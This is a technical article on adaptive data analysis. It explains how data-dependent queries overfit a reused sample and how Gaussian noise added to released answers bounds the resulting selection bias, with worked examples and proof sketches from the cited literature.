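# Adding Gaussian noise to query answers to prevent overfitting in adaptive data analysis

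## What goes wrong when one dataset answers a chain of questions?

In adaptive data analysis, an analyst chooses each question about a dataset based on the answers to earlier ones. Classical statistical theory assumes that the analyst chooses all the questions before looking at the data, but people often plot the data, notice a pattern, and test it on the same records. Any finite sample contains accidental patterns that a second sample from the same source would lack. An analyst who follows up on what she sees will follow up on some of these patterns, and the later answers will seem to confirm them because they come from the same records. This error is called overfitting, and one defence against it is to add random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to every answer before the analyst sees it.

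Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give an everyday example. Bob has data on 1,000 people in a weight-loss study: their weight at three points in time and the activity of 2,000 genes in their blood. He plots the average gene activity and sees little change between the first two time points but a large jump before the third, so he decides to study the later period. He drops the half of the genes that are barely active, correlates each of the remaining 1,000 with the weight change, and reports the gene with the largest correlation. Bob has done nothing dishonest, but different data would have led him to a different period and different genes. The correlation he reports was therefore selected from about 6,000 candidates (2,000 genes times three possible weight changes), and it will probably shrink when somebody repeats the study. The standard corrections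 for multiple testing don't help him much, because they require the tests, and the procedure for choosing them, to be independent of the data.

Overfitting to a reused dataset shows up when results are checked on fresh data. Kaggle, a company that runs prediction contests, scores every submission on one test set throughout a contest and then scores the best entries on another that nobody has used. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) notes that comparing the two scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the reused set. In regression, the same problem is called Freedman's paradox. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes its usual form, in which the analyst picks promising variables by looking at the data, fits a model to them and runs a textbook significance test on the same data, producing a p-value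 that doesn't account for how the variables were picked.

### The vocabulary

A dataset here is n records drawn independently from one source, the population. A *query* is a statistic that the analyst requests, usually the average of some function f over the records. Its *empirical answer*, φ, is its exact value on the dataset, which for an average is φ = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ))/n. Its *population value*, μ, is the query's average answer over fresh datasets from the same source. The analyst wants to know μ, but only φ can be computed from the dataset.

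For a query that she fixed in advance, the gap between φ and μ is pure sampling luck. It averages zero over fresh datasets, and its variance σ², the *sampling variance*, equals the variance of f across single records divided by n. Take n = 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1 per record, figures that will serve as a running example. Then σ² = 0.0001 and σ = 0.01, so a typical answer misses by about 0.01. (Conventions differ: Russo and Zou write σ² for the variance of a single record, and σ²/n for the quantity that is σ² here.)

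The *mechanism* is the procedure that holds the records and decides what answer to release. The simplest mechanism releases φ itself. An *adaptive analyst* sees only the released answers and chooses each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, aims for a mechanism that stays accurate for every analyst, however she chooses her queries. Even an honest analyst like Bob could hardly write down the rule he was following, so a guarantee that depended on the rule would not help him.

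When the data influence the choice of query, the errors may not average zero. The *selection bias* is the expected gap between the empirical answer and the population value of the query T that the analyst chooses, E[φ_T − μ_T]. The *squared error* of a released answer A is E[(A − μ_T)²], which equals the square of the expected error plus the variance of the error. For the exact answer to a fixed query, the bias is zero and the squared error is σ². Adaptive choice can raise the bias, and adding noise is meant to reduce it in exchange for a higher variance.

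### Four hundred sound answers and a false discovery

Dwork and colleagues give a simple case in which exact answers fail badly. Suppose each record holds 400 measurements, say 400 standardised blood tests on one patient, all independent, all Gaussian and all with population mean zero. There is nothing to find. The analyst does not know this, and she wants to combine the tests into one score with a high average. She works in two steps:

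1. She asks for the average of each measurement and receives the exact answers φ₁, …, φ₄₀₀. She notes the sign sᵢ of each, +1 or −1.
2. She asks for the average, over the same records, of the score (s₁x₁ + … + s₄₀₀x₄₀₀)/√400.

Dividing by √400 = 20 keeps the score on the scale of a single measurement, with a standard deviation of 1 per record for any fixed set of signs. If she had chosen the signs before seeing the data, the answer would have missed the truth by about 0.01, like any other answer.

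But she took the signs from the data. The empirical answer to her last query is (s₁φ₁ + … + s₄₀₀φ₄₀₀)/20. Since sᵢ is the sign of φᵢ, each product sᵢφᵢ is |φᵢ|. The absolute value of a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ averages σ√(2/π), here about 0.008. The expected answer is therefore 400 × 0.008 / 20, or about 0.16. With d measurements and n records, it is √(2/π)·√(d/n).

The population value of the score is zero whatever the signs are. The analyst sees 0.16, which is sixteen times the textbook standard error and would look overwhelmingly significant in any ordinary test. The answer varies by only about 0.006 from one dataset to the next, so practically every sample of this size would lead her to the same false discovery. Her squared error is about 0.0255, some 255 times the 0.0001 expected for a query fixed in advance.

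None of the first 400 answers had an unusually large error. With signs fixed beforehand, positive and negative errors mostly cancel, so 400 errors of size 0.01 add up to about 0.2, which is 0.01 after the division by 20. With the observed signs, every error adds in the same direction.

The analyst used only one bit of each answer, its sign, so rounding the answers to three decimals would do little to prevent the false score. If she weights each measurement by the size of its observed average as well as its sign, the false score rises to about 0.2, according to a calculation in Russo and Zou. The failure also occurs without Gaussian data. Smith describes a version with yes/no features and random labels, in which the analyst keeps the features that agree with the label more than half the time and then asks how often a majority vote among them is right. The true rate is 50%, but Smith puts the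 reported rate at 55% when there are a tenth as many queries as records, and at 67% when there are equally many. Two queries are enough if the mechanism releases answers with unlimited precision. The last digits of one answer can then encode the entire dataset, and the analyst can ask what share of records appear on that list. The empirical answer is 1 and the population value is close to 0. Smith grants that this example is contrived, but the sign-weighted score is harder to dismiss because an analyst might naturally add up the indicators that point the right way.

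### How fast the error grows

When the queries are fixed in advance, asking more of them barely increases the worst error. Gaussian errors of several σ are so rare that the largest of k errors has an expected size of at most σ√(2 ln 2k), which is 0.037 for 400 queries and 0.041 for 2,500. The worst error generally grows like √(log k / n) for fixed queries, but like √(k/n) when the analyst may adapt and the mechanism releases exact answers.

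One adaptive step is enough to cause the jump. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, count rounds of adaptivity, where a round is a batch of queries that do not depend on one another's answers. The blood-test analysis has two rounds, and its error already grows as √(k/n) instead of √(log k/n). Their statement assumes suitably rounded answers, which rules out the trick with the last digits. Reducing the false score in the blood-test example from 0.16 to 0.01 would take about 2.5 million records instead of 10,000.

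### Splitting the sample

Textbooks advise collecting fresh data whenever an analysis depends on data already seen. Fresh data are usually expensive and often impractical to collect, so analysts split what they have. If the number of queries k is known at the start, the mechanism can divide the records into k separate parts and answer each query from its own part. No answer then depends on records that influenced the choice of the query, so the selection bias is exactly zero and all of classical statistics applies again.

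Splitting the dataset makes each answer less precise. With 401 queries, each part of the running example holds about 25 records, so the standard error of each answer is 1/√25, or 0.2. That is no better than the worst case of full reuse. It is worse in one respect, because the first 400 answers were accurate to 0.01 under full reuse, whereas splitting reduces the accuracy of every answer, including those to harmless queries. Feldman and Steinke (2017) point out more generally in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* that, in the worst case, exact empirical answers carry the same guarantee as splitting the dataset into k parts, one per query. Smith gives the error of splitting as √(k log k / n), where the extra logarithm comes from requiring all k answers to be accurate at once.

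For n = 10,000 and σ = 0.01 the three situations compare as follows.

| Earlier queries | Largest error if all queries are fixed (upper bound on its average) | Expected error of the sign-weighted query, full reuse | Standard error of each answer, one part per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.037 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2,500 | 0.041 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Splitting works much better when the analyst knows which queries will depend on earlier answers. In the blood-test example only the last query does, so she could split the data in two, using 5,000 records for the first 400 queries and 5,000 for the last, with a standard error of 0.014. Liu and colleagues simulated an analysis with this structure, in which 400 correlations were followed by one query built from them, and splitting gave the lowest error of the methods they tried. Bob's exploration has no clear point where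 adaptive queries begin, and there may be none when a mechanism serves several research teams. Splitting also requires everyone who shares the data to use the same partition. Russo and Zou observe that for time series or network data, it is not clear how to set aside an independent part.

### Adding noise, and where the idea came from

The alternative uses all n records for every query. When the i-th query arrives, the mechanism computes φᵢ, draws a fresh number Zᵢ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance w² (the *noise variance*), and releases Aᵢ = φᵢ + Zᵢ. In the sign-weighted attack, the analyst now sees the sign of φᵢ + Zᵢ. If w is well above σ, this matches the sign of φᵢ only slightly more often than a coin toss would, and most of the cancellation returns. The drawback is that the noise adds variance w² to every released answer, even for a well-meaning analyst whose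 queries would have done no harm without it.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that deterministic mechanisms cannot in general match randomised ones. For any deterministic mechanism, some analyst with unlimited computing power can force a large error on some population within roughly n queries, while randomised mechanisms can handle about n². Against analysts with realistic computing power, however, a deterministic mechanism can extract a few random bits from the sample itself and stretch them into usable noise, given standard cryptographic assumptions.

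The practice of hiding results from analysts predates the theory. In blind analysis, particle physicists deliberately obscure their data, for instance by adding noise or switching labels, and decide what to report while looking at the obscured data. They return to the true data only for the final figures.

The general theory dates from a paper that Dwork and colleagues first circulated in 2014. They posed the problem for arbitrary adaptive analysts and showed that adding independent noise to each answer raises the number of queries a mechanism can safely answer from order n to order n². Their noise followed the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian, and their proof relied on differential privacy, a guarantee that replacing any one record barely changes the distribution of the outputs. In the same year, Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive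 Data Analysis is Hard*, formalised the exchange between analyst and mechanism and proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient mechanism stays accurate for more than about n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman soon lowered that bound to about n², which matches what noise achieves.

Russo and Zou, in work that first appeared in 2015, analysed Gaussian noise and measured what the analyst learns by mutual information, which is how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. *A Minimax Theory for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Wang, Lei and Fienberg, 2016) then recast the problem as a game in which a curator who knows the data but not the population chooses the noise, and an adversary who knows the population but not the data chooses queries to maximise the squared error. Wang, Lei and Fienberg assume that all empirical answers are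 jointly Gaussian, which lets them work out the adversary's best query explicitly.

For general bounded queries, the exact number of records needed to answer adaptively chosen questions is still unknown. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) says the noise-based approach needs about √k/α² records to answer k queries with error α, up to logarithmic factors, and calls it a central question whether some mechanism could need only about √k/α + 1/α².

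## How much bias can one adaptive choice create?

Added noise weakens the sign-weighted score, but an analyst who knew about the noise might find a better way to combine the 400 earlier answers. A guarantee therefore has to cover every choice she could make. Wang and colleagues prove one for an analyst who adapts only once. She fixes the first k−1 queries in advance, sees all their noisy answers, and then chooses the last query however she likes. The proof also identifies which last query creates the most bias.

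### The model

The mechanism releases Aᵢ = φᵢ + Zᵢ for each of the first k−1 queries, as before. Wang and colleagues make two assumptions about the queries that the analyst may ask:

- The empirical answers to any finite set of queries are jointly Gaussian over fresh datasets.
- Each query has a sampling variance of at most σ².

The analyst is also assumed to know the population, including every μᵢ and every correlation between queries, as well as the variance of the noise. She lacks only the sample's records. She can therefore subtract μᵢ from each released answer Aᵢ and study the deviation δᵢ = Aᵢ − μᵢ, which is the sampling error φᵢ − μᵢ plus noise.

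No real analyst knows this much, and one who knows less usually creates less bias. Suppose the true averages of the 400 blood tests were all 0.03 instead of zero, and the analyst weighted each test by its exact observed average. Her score would then mostly reflect the real signal, and it would overstate its population value by about 0.063 instead of 0.2. A bound that holds for the fully informed analyst also holds for her.

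The proof assumes that the answers are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them is Gaussian. This is a stronger assumption than each answer being Gaussian on its own. For example, take a standard Gaussian number X, and let Y equal −X when X lies between −1 and 1, and X otherwise. Both X and Y are Gaussian, but X + Y is exactly zero 68% of the time, so the sum is not Gaussian. The proof relies on this assumption because it makes the best guess of one answer from the others a weighted sum of those others.

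The Gaussian assumption also excludes the trick of encoding the whole dataset in the last digits of one exact answer. That trick relies on a query about a list of records. If the list were fixed in advance and drawn from a vast population, the empirical answer would almost always be exactly zero, so its distribution would be far from Gaussian. The trick produces an error close to 1, whereas in the Gaussian model one exact answer lets the analyst create a bias of at most σ, or 0.01 in the running example.

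### When averages are close enough to Gaussian

Wang and colleagues give an example that meets the assumptions exactly. Each record is a list of d Gaussian measurements, and each query is for the average of a weighted sum of them, where the squared weights add up to at most 1. The blood tests fit this description with d = 400.

For other data, the Gaussian assumption relies on the central limit theorem. *A multivariate Berry–Esseen theorem with explicit constants* (2018) states that a sum of independent random vectors is approximately Gaussian if none of them is "too large". The approximation is good for a handful of queries on 10,000 records with no extreme values. It gets worse as the number of queries grows, because it has to hold for all the answers jointly and each query adds a dimension.

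*Sharp and explicit Berry–Esseen inequalities over convex sets* (Zhilova, 2026) shows how much worse the Gaussian approximation can get as the dimension, here the number of queries, grows. It measures the error as the largest gap between the true and Gaussian probabilities of any convex region. If the fourth moments of the coordinates are bounded, which limits how heavy the tails are, the worst-case error grows linearly with the dimension, and bounding higher moments as well does not improve that rate. With the usual 1/√n decrease in error, the bound for 400 queries on 10,000 records is 400/100 = 4 times some constant. A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing unless the constant is small. Many real datasets will be much closer to Gaussian than the worst case, but the central limit theorem alone does not justify assuming that the answers to 400 arbitrary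 queries are approximately Gaussian.

Wang and colleagues themselves call the assumption "rather strong". They expect it to hold typically only in the limit of large n and when the queries form a Donsker class, meaning that the central limit theorem holds across the whole collection at once. No Donsker class contains infinitely many uncorrelated queries with equal variance, which are the most harmful kind.

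### The best guess after one answer

The case k = 2 already contains most of the idea. The analyst sees one deviation δ, made up of an accident with variance σ² and noise with variance w². Her best guess of the accident is its conditional mean,

σ²/(σ² + w²) · δ.

When the noise variance w² is 20σ², the analyst estimates the sampling error by dividing the released answer's deviation from the population value by 21. If the answer is 0.046 above the population value, which is a typical deviation, her estimate is only about 0.002. The most harmful query she can ask next is the same one again, or its negative if her estimate is negative. The square of her estimate averages σ⁴/(σ² + w²), or σ²/21.

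### The least favourable query after many answers

With k−1 earlier queries, the correlations between them matter. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of these queries, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of φᵢ and φⱼ over fresh datasets. The noise adds w² to each diagonal entry, so the released answers have covariance matrix Σ + w²I, where I is the identity matrix. Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues then follows in five steps.

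1. **Condition on the released answers.** The analyst's choice depends on the data only through what she has seen. Once the released answers are given, the fact that she picked query t reveals nothing more about the records. Her bias is therefore the average, over possible answers, of the conditional bias b(t) = E[φ_t − μ_t | A₁, …, Aₖ₋₁] of the query she picks. No rule can beat picking the t with the largest b(t) every time.

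2. **Compute the conditional bias.** For jointly Gaussian quantities it is b(t) = vᵀ(Σ + w²I)⁻¹δ, where v lists the covariances of φ_t with the earlier answers. Write u for the vector (Σ + w²I)⁻¹δ. The analyst can calculate it, and from here on it is just k−1 fixed numbers. Then b(t) is the covariance of φ_t with the weighted sum U = u₁φ₁ + … + uₖ₋₁φₖ₋₁.

3. **Find the worst query.** The covariance of two quantities is at most the product of their standard deviations, so b(t) is at most σ times the standard deviation of U. The two are equal when φ_t is U itself, rescaled to have variance σ². The least favourable query is thus a weighted sum of the earlier queries.

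4. **Average over the answers.** The largest squared conditional bias is σ² times the variance of U. To average it, replace the earlier answers by k−1 uncorrelated combinations of them, obtained by a rotation. The variances of these combinations are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₖ₋₁ of Σ. The rotation leaves the noise independent, with variance w² in each direction. In direction i the released deviation has variance λᵢ + w², and its weight in U is the deviation divided by λᵢ + w². Its average contribution to the variance of U is λᵢ(λᵢ + w²)/(λᵢ + w²)², which simplifies to λᵢ/(λᵢ + w²). The expected squared conditional bias is therefore σ² Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + w²), where Σᵢ means the sum over all directions.

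5. **Simplify.** Dropping λᵢ from the denominator can only increase the result, which is then (σ²/w²) Σᵢ λᵢ. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the k−1 earlier answers, which is at most (k−1)σ². The expected squared conditional bias is therefore at most (k−1)σ⁴/w².

The worst query's covariance with each earlier answer is proportional to the analyst's guess of that answer's sampling error. The query therefore covaries most strongly with the answers she believes are furthest off, in the direction she believes they are off. If the earlier queries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, she weights each one by its released deviation. This is the sign-weighted attack with weights that use the size of each deviation as well as its sign.

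Wang and colleagues carry out the third step differently. They use the fact that no combination of answers can have negative variance to show that vᵀΣ⁻¹v is at most σ² for any possible list of covariances v. The result is the same, but their proof uses the inverse of Σ, which does not exist if the analyst has asked the same query twice. The argument from covariances also covers that case.

The bound can be tightened a little. The ratio λ/(λ + w²) rises more and more slowly as λ grows, so for a given total variance the sum is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. This gives a maximum of (k−1)σ⁴/(σ² + w²). Wang and colleagues point out that uncorrelated queries with variance σ² reach this value, and they use it to show that their own bound is nearly sharp. The slowing ratio shows that no other set of earlier queries does more harm. (Their printed proof gives the value with σ² in place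 of σ⁴ in the numerator, which cannot be right, since the result would have no units. It also sets w, where it should set w², equal to √(k−1)σ².)

The link between harm and covariance also holds for data that are not Gaussian. In *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, Shenfeld and Ligett (2021) consider any query that averages a function q over the records. For each possible record x, they define a Bayes factor, which is the probability of x given the answers so far divided by its probability in the population. The conditional bias of the query equals the covariance, over the population, between q and this Bayes factor. A query therefore does harm to the extent that q is high for records that, judging by the answers, are over-represented in the sample. A query uncorrelated with the Bayes factor would have no bias, even if the earlier answers revealed the whole sample. In the Gaussian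 model, the weighted sum U plays the role of the Bayes factor.

### Why the bias is squared before it is averaged

Wang and colleagues state Theorem 1 as a bound on the square of the average bias, (E[b])². Their proof bounds the average of the squared conditional bias, E[b²]. This is a stronger result because E[b²] equals (E[b])² plus the variance of b.

An analyst can make that difference as large as possible by tossing a coin. She works out the most harmful score, then asks for either that score or its negative, depending on the toss. The empirical answer is equally likely to be far too high or too low by the same amount. Her average bias is therefore zero, so a bound on (E[b])² would not reveal the problem, even though every answer is as wrong as it would be without the coin toss.

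The squared error does register the damage. Given the released answers, the error of the final answer has a mean of b and a variance made up of two parts, the remaining uncertainty about φ_T and the fresh noise. Averaging over the answers gives

E[(Aₖ − μ_T)²] = E[b²] + E[Var(φ_T | A₁, …, Aₖ₋₁)] + w².

The middle term is at most σ², since learning the earlier answers cannot increase the variance of a Gaussian quantity. The squared error is therefore at most (k−1)σ⁴/w² + σ² + w². Replacing E[b²] with (E[b])² would leave out the variance of b, which is the whole problem in the coin-tossing case. Russo and Zou take the same precaution in their general bound on selection bias. They bound the average squared bias given the chosen query before bounding the average bias.

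### Four hundred different queries

In the running example, σ = 0.01 and there are 400 earlier queries. If we set the noise variance w² to √(k−1)σ² = 20σ², as Wang and colleagues do in Theorem 1, the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.045.

If the 400 queries are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², all 400 eigenvalues equal σ². Without noise, each ratio λ/(λ + w²) is 1 and the squared bias is 400σ², so the bias is 20σ, or 0.2. This is the same false score that the analyst got by weighting the exact blood-test averages by their size. With noise, each ratio falls to 1/21 and the squared bias is 400σ²/21 = 19.05σ², just under the simple bound of 20σ². The bias therefore falls from 0.2 to about 0.044.

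The analyst still learns something from every noisy answer. The released deviation has the same sign as the sample's chance error 57% of the time, and each answer explains 1/21 of the variance of that error. Combining 400 answers can still produce a bias more than four times the ordinary standard error. An analyst who uses only the signs gets a bias of about 0.035, slightly below the maximum possible, compared with 0.16 when the answers were exact.

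The expected squared error of the final released answer is 40σ², which consists of 19.05σ² of squared bias, 0.95σ² of remaining sampling variance and 20σ² from the noise added to that answer. The bound in Theorem 1, (2√(k−1) + 1)σ², is 41σ². The final answer's typical error is 0.063, compared with 0.2 when the mechanism adds no noise. But the noise also increases the typical error of each earlier answer from 0.01 to 0.046.

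For this analyst, E[b²] and (E[b])² are nearly equal, because her conditional bias b depends on the combined size of 400 deviations, which varies little from one dataset to the next. The value of (E[b])² is 19.02σ².

### One query asked 400 times

If the noise in each answer is independent, an analyst can remove most of it by asking the same query repeatedly and averaging the answers. With 400 answers, the variance of the noise falls from 20σ² to σ²/20. She then knows the empirical answer to within about 0.002, almost as if the mechanism had added no noise.

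This gains her very little. The 400 empirical answers are all the same number, so the covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 400σ² and 399 eigenvalues of zero. The expected squared conditional bias is

σ² · 400σ²/(400σ² + 20σ²) = 0.95σ².

The analyst now knows the sampling error of one query almost exactly, but that error has a typical size of σ. The worst she can do is ask the same query again, with the sign chosen to suit her, which creates a bias no larger than an ordinary sampling error. The simple bound of 20σ² is much too large here because it depends only on the total variance of the earlier answers, which is 400σ² in both cases.

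Between the two extremes, suppose the analyst asks m different, uncorrelated queries, each 400/m times. There are then m eigenvalues equal to 400σ²/m, and the formula gives a squared bias of 20mσ²/(20 + m).

| Different queries | Times each is asked | Squared bias without noise | Squared bias with w² = 20σ² | Size of the bias with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1σ² | 0.95σ² | 0.010 |
| 4 | 100 | 4σ² | 3.33σ² | 0.018 |
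| 20 | 20 | 20σ² | 10σ² | 0.032 |
| 100 | 4 | 100σ² | 16.67σ² | 0.041 |
| 400 | 1 | 400σ² | 19.05σ² | 0.044 |

(The last column is the square root of the expected squared conditional bias, for σ = 0.01.)

Noise barely reduces the bias from an analyst who repeats the same query, but that bias was small to begin with. For the analyst who can create the most bias, noise reduces the squared bias by a factor of 21. Varied queries create more bias than repeated ones because the worst final query can combine chance errors from many directions.

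In ridge regression, a method that shrinks estimates to avoid overfitting, the sum of λ/(λ + w²) is called the effective degrees of freedom. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains it as a count of dimensions. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its eigenvalue λ is far above the threshold, here w², and as nearly 0 if it is far below. The squared bias is then σ² times the number of directions in which the analyst can detect the sample's accidents despite the noise. Repeating a query lets the analyst measure one direction more accurately, which moves that direction's count toward 1 but never above it.

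*Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) notes that, in the same kind of Gaussian model, a direction the data already identify well adds almost exactly one degree of freedom, while the mutual information about it keeps growing logarithmically. The 400 repeated answers carry ½ ln 21, or about 1.5 nats, of information about the data. Russo and Zou's general inequality bounds the squared bias by 2σ² times the mutual information, so it allows 3.0σ² here, while the true maximum is 0.95σ². With 40,000 repetitions it would allow 7.6σ², although the true maximum would still be below σ². For 400 uncorrelated queries the inequality gives 19.5σ², very close to the exact 19.05σ².

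The number of directions also limits the bias an analyst can create when each record holds few measurements. If each record holds only 20 Gaussian measurements and every query is a weighted sum of them, at most 20 eigenvalues are nonzero. The squared bias then cannot exceed 20σ², however many queries she asks, and it reaches that value only if the mechanism adds no noise. With 400 earlier queries and w² = 20σ², the largest squared bias she can achieve is 10σ², by spreading her queries evenly over the 20 directions.

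## Does the bound survive when every question is adaptive?

Theorem 1 lets the analyst adapt only at the last query, so it does not cover an exploration like Bob's, which adapted at every step. Small biases do not compound over the 400 rounds even if the analyst chooses every query after seeing all the earlier answers and follows up on each promising lead as it appears. Wang and colleagues and Russo and Zou prove this by quite different methods, and in the running example their bounds are both within 5% of the simple one-step bound.

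The model stays the same, except that the noise variance may now differ between rounds. The noise in the i-th answer has variance wᵢ².

### Removing the choices one at a time

The proof of Theorem 1 averages over the released answers, so it needs their joint distribution. When the analyst fixes the queries in advance, the released deviations are jointly Gaussian with covariance Σ + w²I. This no longer holds when she chooses queries adaptively. Suppose she asks one query and then asks either the same query again or its negative, whichever she expects to come out too high. Her second empirical answer is then too high on average, and Σ depends on the first answer.

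But the calculation still works for any one history. As in the one-step case, the analyst's choices reveal nothing about the records beyond the answers she has seen. Given the history, the remaining uncertainty about the data is therefore Gaussian, as if she had fixed the same queries in advance. The conditional bias of a query is still its covariance with the weighted sum U of the earlier empirical answers, and the largest squared conditional bias is still σ² times the variance of U. We write fᵢ for the variance of U after i answers, treating the weights as known numbers. We still need to bound the average of fₖ₋₁.

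Wang and colleagues work backwards from the last query:

1. Whatever rule the analyst uses for query k, her squared conditional bias is at most σ²fₖ₋₁. The rule for query k no longer matters.
2. Hold the first k−2 answers fixed and let her choose query k−1 however she likes. Averaged over the answer she will receive, fₖ₋₁ is at most fₖ₋₂ plus an amount that depends on neither the history nor her choice. The rule for query k−1 no longer matters either.
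3. Repeat this for every earlier query, down to f₀ = 0, when she has seen nothing. The average of fₖ₋₁ is at most the sum of the amounts added along the way.

To find the amount that one answer adds, consider what the analyst knows just before it arrives. She can predict the released deviation from the earlier ones. The empirical answer still has some remaining variance s², which is at most σ². The released deviation will differ from her prediction by a surprise with mean zero and variance s² + wᵢ². Only this surprise changes her estimates. Let R be the new empirical answer minus the weighted sum of earlier empirical answers that corresponds to her prediction. The new U is then the old U plus R times surprise/(s² + wᵢ²). Because the surprise averages zero, the cross term between the old U and R disappears, and f grows on average by

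Var(R) · E[surprise²] / (s² + wᵢ²)².

The variance of R is at most σ², the average squared surprise is at most σ² + wᵢ², and the denominator is at least wᵢ⁴. Together these give Wang and colleagues' bound of σ²/wᵢ² + σ⁴/wᵢ⁴ for each step. Multiplying by σ² and adding up the steps gives their Theorem 3:

(E[φ_T − μ_T])² ≤ σ⁴ Σᵢ (1/wᵢ² + σ²/wᵢ⁴).

As in Theorem 1, the proof bounds the average of the squared conditional bias, so an analyst can't get around the bound by tossing a coin. In the running example, with wᵢ² = 20σ², each of the 400 answers adds 0.0525σ², for a total of 21σ². Adding the sampling variance and the noise in the last answer brings the bound on the squared error to 42σ², compared with 41σ² when only the last query is adaptive.

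The step can be made sharper, because the three quantities cannot all be at their extremes together. The average squared surprise is exactly s² + wᵢ², which cancels one factor of the denominator and leaves Var(R)/(s² + wᵢ²). The variance of R is at most s², since s² also includes the effect of the noise in the earlier answers on her prediction. Each answer therefore adds at most s²/(s² + wᵢ²), which is at most σ²/(σ² + wᵢ²), and the squared conditional bias averages at most

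σ⁴ Σᵢ 1/(σ² + wᵢ²).

This is 19.05σ² in the running example, exactly what an analyst achieves with 400 uncorrelated queries fixed in advance and one adaptive query at the end. In the Gaussian model, then, the freedom to adapt at every step does not raise the worst case at all. (The lemma that Wang and colleagues print for this step is stated as an equality, but it uses the variance that the new answer would have without any history. That makes the right-hand side too large, so Theorem 3 is still valid, only slightly loose.)

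### From information to bias

Russo and Zou never work out the most harmful query. They measure how strongly the analyst's choice depends on the accidents of the sample, and then show that a weak dependence cannot produce a large bias. Their measure is the mutual information between two random quantities X and Y,

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log[P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats. It is zero when X and Y are independent. It also equals the average, over the values of X, of the divergence between the distribution of Y given X and the overall distribution of Y. Here the divergence D(P‖Q) of two distributions is the average of log(P/Q) under P.

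Their theorem also needs a condition on the tails of the empirical answers. A random variable X with mean μ is *σ-sub-Gaussian* if E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ. A Gaussian variable with variance σ² satisfies this with equality, and every bounded variable satisfies it for some σ.

Let φ, without a subscript, stand for the list of all the empirical answers that the analyst might have requested. If each of them is σ-sub-Gaussian, then

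|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 I(T;φ)).

The proof is short:

1. The mutual information I(T;φ) is the average, over the queries t that she might choose, of the divergence between the distribution of φ given T = t and its overall distribution. Keeping only the entry φ_t, the answer she reports, cannot increase the divergence.
2. For any function g, D(P‖Q) is at least E_P[g] − log E_Q[exp(g)]. Take g = λ(φ_t − μ_t), and write Δ_t for the average of φ_t − μ_t over the datasets on which she chooses t. The sub-Gaussian condition then shows that the divergence is at least λΔ_t − λ²σ²/2.
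3. The best choice of λ is Δ_t/σ², which makes this Δ_t²/(2σ²).
4. Averaging over t gives E[Δ_T²] ≤ 2σ² I(T;φ). The square of an average is at most the average of the square, and the result follows.

Suppose the analyst sees 400 exact, independent answers and reports the largest. Each answer is equally likely to be the largest, so her choice carries ln 400, or about 6.0, nats of information. The bound then limits the bias to 0.035, and the true bias is about 0.030. Russo and Zou note that for the largest of m independent Gaussian answers, the bound approaches equality as m grows. The bound is less tight for the sign-weighted score, where she picks one of 2⁴⁰⁰ equally likely patterns of signs. That choice carries 277 nats and allows a bias of 0.235, while the true bias is 0.16.

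### How information adds up

For an analyst who adapts at every step, nobody could compute I(T;φ) directly without knowing her rule. It can still be bounded through the answers she receives. Let Hᵢ be the history after i rounds, meaning all the queries and released answers up to that point. The composition lemma of Russo and Zou is

I(Tₖ;φ) ≤ I(Hₖ₋₁;φ) = Σᵢ I(Aᵢ; φ_Tᵢ | Hᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ).

The inequality holds because the analyst bases her last choice on the history, so the choice cannot carry more information about the data than the history does. For the equality, the chain rule splits the information in the history into what each round adds to the rounds before it. Her choice of query adds no information, because she based it on the earlier rounds. The released answer adds information only about the empirical answer to which the mechanism added the noise. Russo and Zou suggest thinking of the total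 as the analyst's budget, set in advance from the size of the data and her tolerance for bias. Each query uses up part of the budget, and once it runs out, the analysis has to stop for the guarantee to hold.

The information in one noisy answer has an exact formula. If a Gaussian quantity has variance s² and the mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise with variance w², the result carries ½ log(1 + s²/w²) nats about the quantity. Given the history, the variance of the next empirical answer is at most σ², so the i-th answer reveals at most

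½ log(1 + σ²/wᵢ²) ≤ σ²/(2wᵢ²).

In the running example, this is 0.0244 nats, or about 0.035 bits. All 400 answers together reveal at most 9.8 nats, or 14 bits, whereas the signs of 400 exact answers would have revealed 400 bits.

Together, the three results bound the squared bias by σ² Σᵢ log(1 + σ²/wᵢ²), but Step 4 of the proof bounds only the average of Δ_T², the squared bias given only which query the analyst chose. This average can be zero even when the errors are large. For the analyst who tosses a coin between the most harmful score and its negative, Δ_t is zero for every t, because any score she picks is as likely to be far too high as far too low.

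Applying the argument to the whole history closes the gap. Condition on both the history and the chosen query, so that the average error of the reported answer is the conditional bias b. Steps 2 and 3 work as before and show that the divergence is at least b²/(2σ²). Since the choice adds no information to the history, averaging gives E[b²] ≤ 2σ² I(Hₖ₋₁;φ), and hence

E[b²] ≤ σ² Σᵢ log(1 + σ²/wᵢ²) ≤ σ⁴ Σᵢ 1/wᵢ².

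With equal noise in every round, the last expression is (k−1)σ⁴/w², the same bound that Theorem 1 gives for a single adaptive step.

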